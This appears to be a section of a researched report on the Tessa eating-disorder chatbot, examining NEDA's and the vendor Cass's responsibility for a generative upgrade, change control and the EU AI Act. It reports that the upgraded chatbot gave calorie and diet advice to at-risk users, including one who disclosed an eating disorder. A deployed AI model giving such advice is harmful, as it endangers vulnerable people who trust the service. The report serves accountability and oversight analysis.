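The argument over who knew and who approved involves four questions that need separate answers: whether the contract permitted the change, whether Cass notified NEDA, whether anyone at NEDA could have inferred the change, and whether anyone approved the feature for people at risk of eating disorders.

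The signed contract, including any amendments and standard terms, would settle whether Cass had permission, but neither organisation has published it. Thompson and Rauws could both be describing it honestly if it defined the service as running Body Positive but also let Cass update its software without asking. They cannot both be right if it expressly excluded generative programming, as Thompson's "zero opportunity" suggests, or expressly included the new feature, as the stronger version of Rauws's claim suggests.

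A general clause about updates seems more likely than either. Tessa went live in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, when fewer people would have thought to mention generative AI in a contract for a scripted chatbot. NEDA also did not pay for the service, so Cass may have supplied it on standard terms. Thompson called it an "arrangement", which could include emails and conversations as well as the contract. These might show what both sides expected even if the contract did not cover generative AI.

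### Whether Cass told NEDA

On the evidence so far, Thompson's claim that Cass did not tell NEDA about the change is compatible with Rauws's claim that Cass kept to the contract, because a contract can permit a change that the customer never learns about. Thompson's denial is categorical, and Rauws did not contradict it in his published remarks about the upgrade. His only suggestion that NEDA had any contact with the feature is the early 2023 complaint.

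Cass's messages to NEDA from around the time of the launch, whether emails, release notes or meeting minutes, would decide the matter, and their wording would be important. If Cass had sent its customers a notice announcing an "enhanced question and answer feature", the company could say that it had notified NEDA, and Thompson could still say that nobody had told her Tessa could now write its own answers. A customer who believed that Tessa was a closed system might take the name to mean only a longer list of prewritten replies.

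### What NEDA could have worked out

NEDA called Tessa "AI-assisted technology" when it announced the end of the helpline in March 2023, but the tested version already used some AI, so the phrase does not show that NEDA knew about the upgrade. NEDA was also expecting changes. Chase told Gizmodo that the "fully implemented" version was not yet online, and WHYY reported that material on bingeing, weight concerns and regular eating was in development. An employee who noticed unfamiliar replies could have assumed they came from this work.

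The disclaimers on the generated answers would not have helped much either. Rauws told The New York Times that they advised users to consult a professional. A scripted chatbot could give the same advice. A quick test could also have missed the feature. When Gizmodo's reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" in late May, Tessa offered nothing. Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer who tried Tessa after the March announcement, said in a story carried by WHYY that it gave her links and resources unrelated to her questions. That was a reason to doubt Tessa's usefulness, but not a clear sign that it was composing text.

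Someone who knew Tessa's script had a better chance of recognizing generated answers. According to WMAR, Fitzsimmons-Craft concluded from Maxwell's conversation with Tessa that the chatbot was improvising with AI-generated text. If NEDA had sent her the answer it reportedly complained about in early 2023, she might have reached the same conclusion then. NEDA therefore probably could have found out that Tessa was generating answers, though there is no public evidence that anyone there did. NEDA's internal emails about the two complaints would show what its staff suspected, and records of any tests they ran after the upgrade would show whether they had seen generated answers.

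### Who approved the feature for these users

Even a contract that clearly allowed the upgrade would not show that anyone had judged it safe for people at risk of eating disorders. Thompson says NEDA made no such judgement, and Fitzsimmons-Craft is very unlikely to have made one, given her view that AI was not ready for this population. Rauws has described the feature's general safeguards but has not named a clinician or anyone else who reviewed it for NEDA's users.

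A dated approval from before the launch, with the reviewer's name and the test questions about food and weight that Tessa had to answer, would show who approved the change. Cass could release this document, if it has one, without exposing any user's conversation. If no such document exists, Thompson, Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft could all still be right about their own part, because Cass may have upgraded all its chatbots together, under a contract that did not forbid it, without anyone considering Tessa's users separately.

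## How responsibility for Tessa's answers was divided

During the 2019–2020 study, the researchers who wrote Tessa's course also read its conversations and rewrote faulty replies. After Tessa opened to the public, Cass ran the software and NEDA offered it to visitors. It is unclear who, if anyone, still read the conversations.

| Task | 2019–2020 study | 2022–2023 public service |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the script | The researchers wrote Body Positive. Cass, then called X2AI, supplied shared functions such as the crisis module. | The researchers had written Body Positive. Unknown who wrote the snack advice reported in October 2022. |
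| Changing the software | Cass changed the platform. The researchers could edit the script and fix minor bugs. | Cass. Unknown whether the researchers could still edit the script. |
| Reading transcripts | Seven of the researchers, every month | Unknown |
| Offering Tessa to the public | The researchers, through social media and a screening survey | NEDA, on its website |
| Correcting an answer | The researchers reworded replies, and Cass's engineers fixed platform faults. | Cass, after NEDA or a user reported a problem. Unknown whether the researchers saw the corrections. |
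| Taking Tessa offline | Unknown | NEDA made the decision. Unknown who switched off the software. |

Cass could change the public chatbot without showing the researchers first. During the study, it could also change parts of its platform this way, but the researchers read the transcripts every month and found many of the resulting faults. The generative feature ran for months before Sharon Maxwell's conversation, and neither Cass nor NEDA has said that anyone regularly read transcripts in that time.

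Cass could at least look through the messages afterwards, since it told NEDA in May 2023 what share of more than 25,000 had been "off messaging". Reading 25,000 messages would have taken about 10 to 13 hours at the pace of the study's readers, who got through 4,000 to 5,000 lines in up to two hours. Generated answers may be longer than scripted ones, but even twice that time would have been manageable for a service that had run for over a year.

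Cass could also correct Tessa's answers without going through the researchers. It said it fixed reported flaws in less than an hour, which protected the next user but left little time for an eating disorder specialist to check the new answer.

### The case for holding Cass responsible

Cass added the generative feature, included Tessa in the upgrade and ran the software that sent the answers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Cass had administered that software for NEDA from the start. Cass therefore had ample opportunity to learn what Tessa was for. Nobody outside the company could have tested the feature before launch unless Cass told them about it. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists the company as both developer and deployer of Tessa, and NEDA only as a deployer.

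NEDA's complaint in early 2023 strengthens this case. By Rauws's own account, NEDA told Cass that a generated answer had broken its guidelines, so Cass knew months before Maxwell's conversation that the new feature could do this. Cass corrected the answer and kept the feature running. Unlike a scripted chatbot, a generative model can repeat a corrected mistake in different words. The complaint gave Cass a reason to test the feature on many similar questions, and Cass has not said whether it did.

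Cass's best defence is that the contract allowed the upgrade. If so, NEDA accepted some of the risk of software changes. But a contract that allows an upgrade doesn't require the vendor to give it to every customer, and Tessa's users had no say in the contract. NEDA also couldn't weigh the risk of a feature it didn't know about. Rauws's other defence, that the answers carried disclaimers, is weaker. As the technology news site Futurism argued, telling someone to see a doctor does not cancel the harm of telling them to count calories.

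### The case for holding NEDA responsible

Futurism also faulted NEDA because NEDA, not Cass, offered Tessa to visitors to its website. Many of them would have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the charity.

NEDA then promoted Tessa as it closed the helpline. In her March 31 email to helpline volunteers, Thompson called it "a moderated, fully automated resource", according to Michigan Public. A volunteer could easily have taken "moderated" to mean that a person was monitoring the conversations. The researchers had used the word to describe how the chatbot guided users through the course, and NEDA may have meant the same, but it has not identified anyone who was monitoring the conversations.

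It is also unclear whom NEDA meant Tessa to serve. The Wall Street Journal reported that NEDA offered it to visitors at risk, but not to people deemed to have eating disorders. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft had told MDedge that people who screened positive for a disorder would get it too. If there was a restriction, it did not work inside the conversation, because Tessa gave Alexis Conason diet advice after she said she had an eating disorder.

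NEDA had received at least one complaint about food advice, in October 2022, and, if Rauws is right, another complaint about an answer in early 2023. Rich Birhanzel, head of the health industry business at the consulting firm Accenture, told The Wall Street Journal that he advises clients to test any chatbot thoroughly and to have "full visibility" into the data behind it. NEDA may not have had the staff to inspect a model, but its employees could have typed in a couple of dozen questions about losing weight. Three outsiders got the diet advice in May 2023 by asking Tessa questions.

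If Cass never told NEDA about the upgrade, it isn't fair to blame NEDA for approving it. NEDA still had a duty to know whether anyone was reading the conversations on its service. That duty didn't depend on generative AI, because a bad scripted reply could also have gone unnoticed.

Sharp and colleagues spread responsibility more widely. They write that the multidisciplinary teams behind such chatbots "remain responsible for ethical and safe care", and object that members of the public had to raise the alarm on social media. The principle is reasonable but of little help with Tessa, because each member of the team could assume that another was checking the answers.

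### What the researchers could still control

The researchers stayed involved after supplying the script. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that her group was working with X2AI to put the chatbot on NEDA's website. On January 19, 2022, about a month before the launch, Chan and colleagues published advice to keep reading transcripts even after a programme is finished. NEDA and X2AI therefore had a public warning that a later change could introduce new faults.

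There is no evidence that, after the launch, the researchers could read users' conversations or block changes to Cass's software. Branley-Bell, Feiner and Prossnegg point out in *Ethical Implications of AI-Powered Chatbots* (2024) that research groups usually cannot keep monitoring a tool once the project's funding ends. They still think the researchers had a special obligation to warn NEDA about the dangers of updates, but acknowledge that they do not know whether the researchers did so privately.

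The researchers did control what they said about Tessa in public. In May 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft was still assuring reporters that the chatbot could not go off the rails, which had been true of the version she tested. She could have tried the live version before vouching for it. Not doing so was a much smaller failing than switching on the generative AI feature or running the service with no one known to be reading its answers, but her assurance carried weight because she had helped build Tessa.

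### Whether it matters that NEDA paid nothing

NEDA had helped to fund Tessa's development, but Cass ran the public service for free. That probably weakened NEDA's position as a customer, since a charity that pays nothing may find it harder to demand a custom version, advance notice of updates or regular reports, and the vendor has less money to provide them. The free arrangement also makes it more likely that Cass gave Tessa the same upgrade as its paying customers to avoid the extra cost of maintaining a separate old version.

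NEDA did not pay for Tessa, which helps explain why nobody checked its answers. This is a poor excuse, because both organisations had the same duty to users whether or not NEDA paid. A calorie target was just as dangerous to a person with an eating disorder as it would have been from a paid service. NEDA could have spent some of what it saved on someone to read Tessa's answers part-time. If Cass could not afford to check a new feature for this audience, it could have left the feature off.

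### The missing controls

Change control means reviewing, testing and approving each change to a working system before it reaches users. Reddy and Reddy list weak change control first among eight failures they see in Tessa. They match each failure to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security and privacy measures. Its controls for changes include formal approval, limits on who can make them, and testing by the developer. For Tessa, that would have meant Cass describing the generative feature to NEDA, testing it on questions about food and weight, and waiting for approval from someone who knew eating disorders.

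Two more of the eight failures concern management. Reddy and Reddy argue that nobody tracked where the vendor's material came from, and that monitoring, adversarial testing and plans for restoring an earlier version were inadequate. With a stored copy of the scripted chatbot, NEDA could have offered the tested course again in May 2023 instead of withdrawing Tessa altogether. It is not known whether Cass kept one.

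The other five are faults in the software:

- It did not recognise risky questions.
- It did not block dangerous answers before sending them.
- It did not pass users in crisis to a person.
- It did not remember warning signs from earlier in a conversation.
- It did not shut itself down or switch to safe replies when something went wrong.

The evidence for these claims varies because Reddy and Reddy worked from press reports and had neither Cass's logs nor its code. The published conversations clearly support the first two, and NEDA's manual withdrawal of Tessa supports the last. The point about crises is doubtful, since the tested version had a module that referred users to a hotline, and no published test shows whether the 2023 version still had it. No direct evidence shows how the software handled earlier messages.

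Reddy and Reddy infer from the harmful advice users received that nobody had rigorously vetted the change, but Cass might have reviewed the feature and missed the problem. They also mistakenly believed Tessa was still scripted. Their recommendation to vet changes still holds, because a feature that generates its own answers needs approval even more than a new template does. The catalogue they use for comparison is mandatory for US federal agencies but not for a charity and its vendor, so the comparison identifies missing good practice but doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

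### How the EU's AI Act would treat the upgrade

Tessa was a US service, so the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is only a comparison here. The comparison is useful because the Act has rules on who is responsible for a system after someone changes it.

Branley-Bell and colleagues applied the version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before it became law. They placed the original Tessa in the "limited risk" category, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. They chose this category because NEDA presented Tessa as a "wellness chatbot", not a medical device, and because it chose from a fixed set of answers, much like a helpline worker reading from a list. They considered the switch to generated answers a substantial change, since even the developers could no longer be sure what the chatbot would tell people. In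 their view, the transparency duty should cover such changes, so the failure to tell users about the switch might have breached it.

They concluded that the main responsibility appeared to lie with NEDA because it deployed the chatbot. They reasoned that NEDA had been involved since development, so it presumably knew some of the risks and "didn't act prudently when introducing the subsequent changes". This is the weakest step in their argument, because Cass introduced the changes. They do report NEDA's claim that it was unaware of the changes, and they sensibly conclude that contracts and constant monitoring are important even for limited-risk chatbots.

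The AI Act's current text gives more support to holding Cass responsible, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as of July 2026) makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its "provider", the party with the main legal duties. The original provider loses that role but must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

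Cass would probably have been responsible for the modified system whether Cass or NEDA had been Tessa's original provider. If Cass had been the provider, it would have remained so after upgrading its own product. If NEDA had been the provider, for example because it had put its name on the chatbot, the upgrade would have made Cass the provider instead. NEDA would still have had its own duties as a deployer.

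This depends on whether Tessa would count as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a therapy chatbot is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Software intended to prevent a disease can be a medical device, but software for general wellbeing is not. Branley-Bell and colleagues describe Tessa as a tool for assessing one's own symptoms and finding support, but it delivered a course meant to prevent eating disorders, and researchers had tested whether the course prevented them. That makes the high-risk category more plausible than Branley-Bell and colleagues allowed, regardless of what NEDA called the chatbot.

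One must also decide whether an upgrade is "substantial". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the model inside a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The answer depends partly on whether the tool's first official assessment anticipated such a change. An assessment of the scripted Tessa would hardly have anticipated generated answers unless Cass had described its plans very broadly. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment's scope, a problem similar to that of a vague update clause in a contract. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

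The high-risk duties for medical devices will not apply until August 2028. If Tessa were only a limited-risk system, the Article 25 rule on substantial modifications would not cover it. The transparency duty that has applied since August 2, 2026 requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, which Tessa's users already knew. Branley-Bell and colleagues wanted vendors to announce when a scripted chatbot becomes able to compose its own answers, but the duty does not clearly require this.

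### What happened after May 2023

NEDA said in its withdrawal statement that it had learned of the problem on Monday night, May 29, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). It took Tessa down the next day. Both NEDA and Cass apologised, though they still disagreed about what had happened. In a statement to Michigan Public's reporter, Thompson said that NEDA regretted that "certain decisions" had disappointed people in the eating disorders community, and that its resources were limited. In it, Thompson apologised for NEDA's choices in general but did not accept responsibility for Tessa's answers.

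Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all its content. This would have given the researchers the review they apparently did not have in 2022. To meet the condition, either Cass would have had to remove the generative feature or the researchers would have had to accept a test on sample questions. Thompson did not mention later changes to the software. Without a rule for such changes, Cass could have altered a revalidated Tessa as it had altered the original.

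The newspaper expected the chatbot to return, and Thompson said, "We're not shutting down technology." There is no public sign that the chatbot has returned. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA)'s homepage, last modified in October 2026, offers a screening tool, a treatment finder and advice on helping someone else, but no chatbot. Neither NEDA nor the researchers appear to have announced that they finished or abandoned the revalidation.

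Cass's later history is harder to follow. An undated directory entry, *Cass AI Company*, describes it as a generative AI startup that "made ChatGPT safe" for 39 enterprise customers. The entry must have been written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it may predate Tessa's withdrawal, and it reads like the company's own advertising. It also claims "30,000,000 covered lives", which probably means people whose health plan or employer offers the service, not people who use it. An undated profile in MarketScale, a trade publication, lists Rauws as Cass's founder and chief executive. Neither page establishes that Cass was still selling generative chatbots in 2026, and the notice that year that X2AI Inc. had gone out of business gives reason to doubt it.

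No lawsuit or regulatory action over Tessa appears in the June 2023 news coverage or on the AI Incident Database's page about Cass. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the articles came out within weeks of Tessa's withdrawal and the database collects incident reports, not court records.
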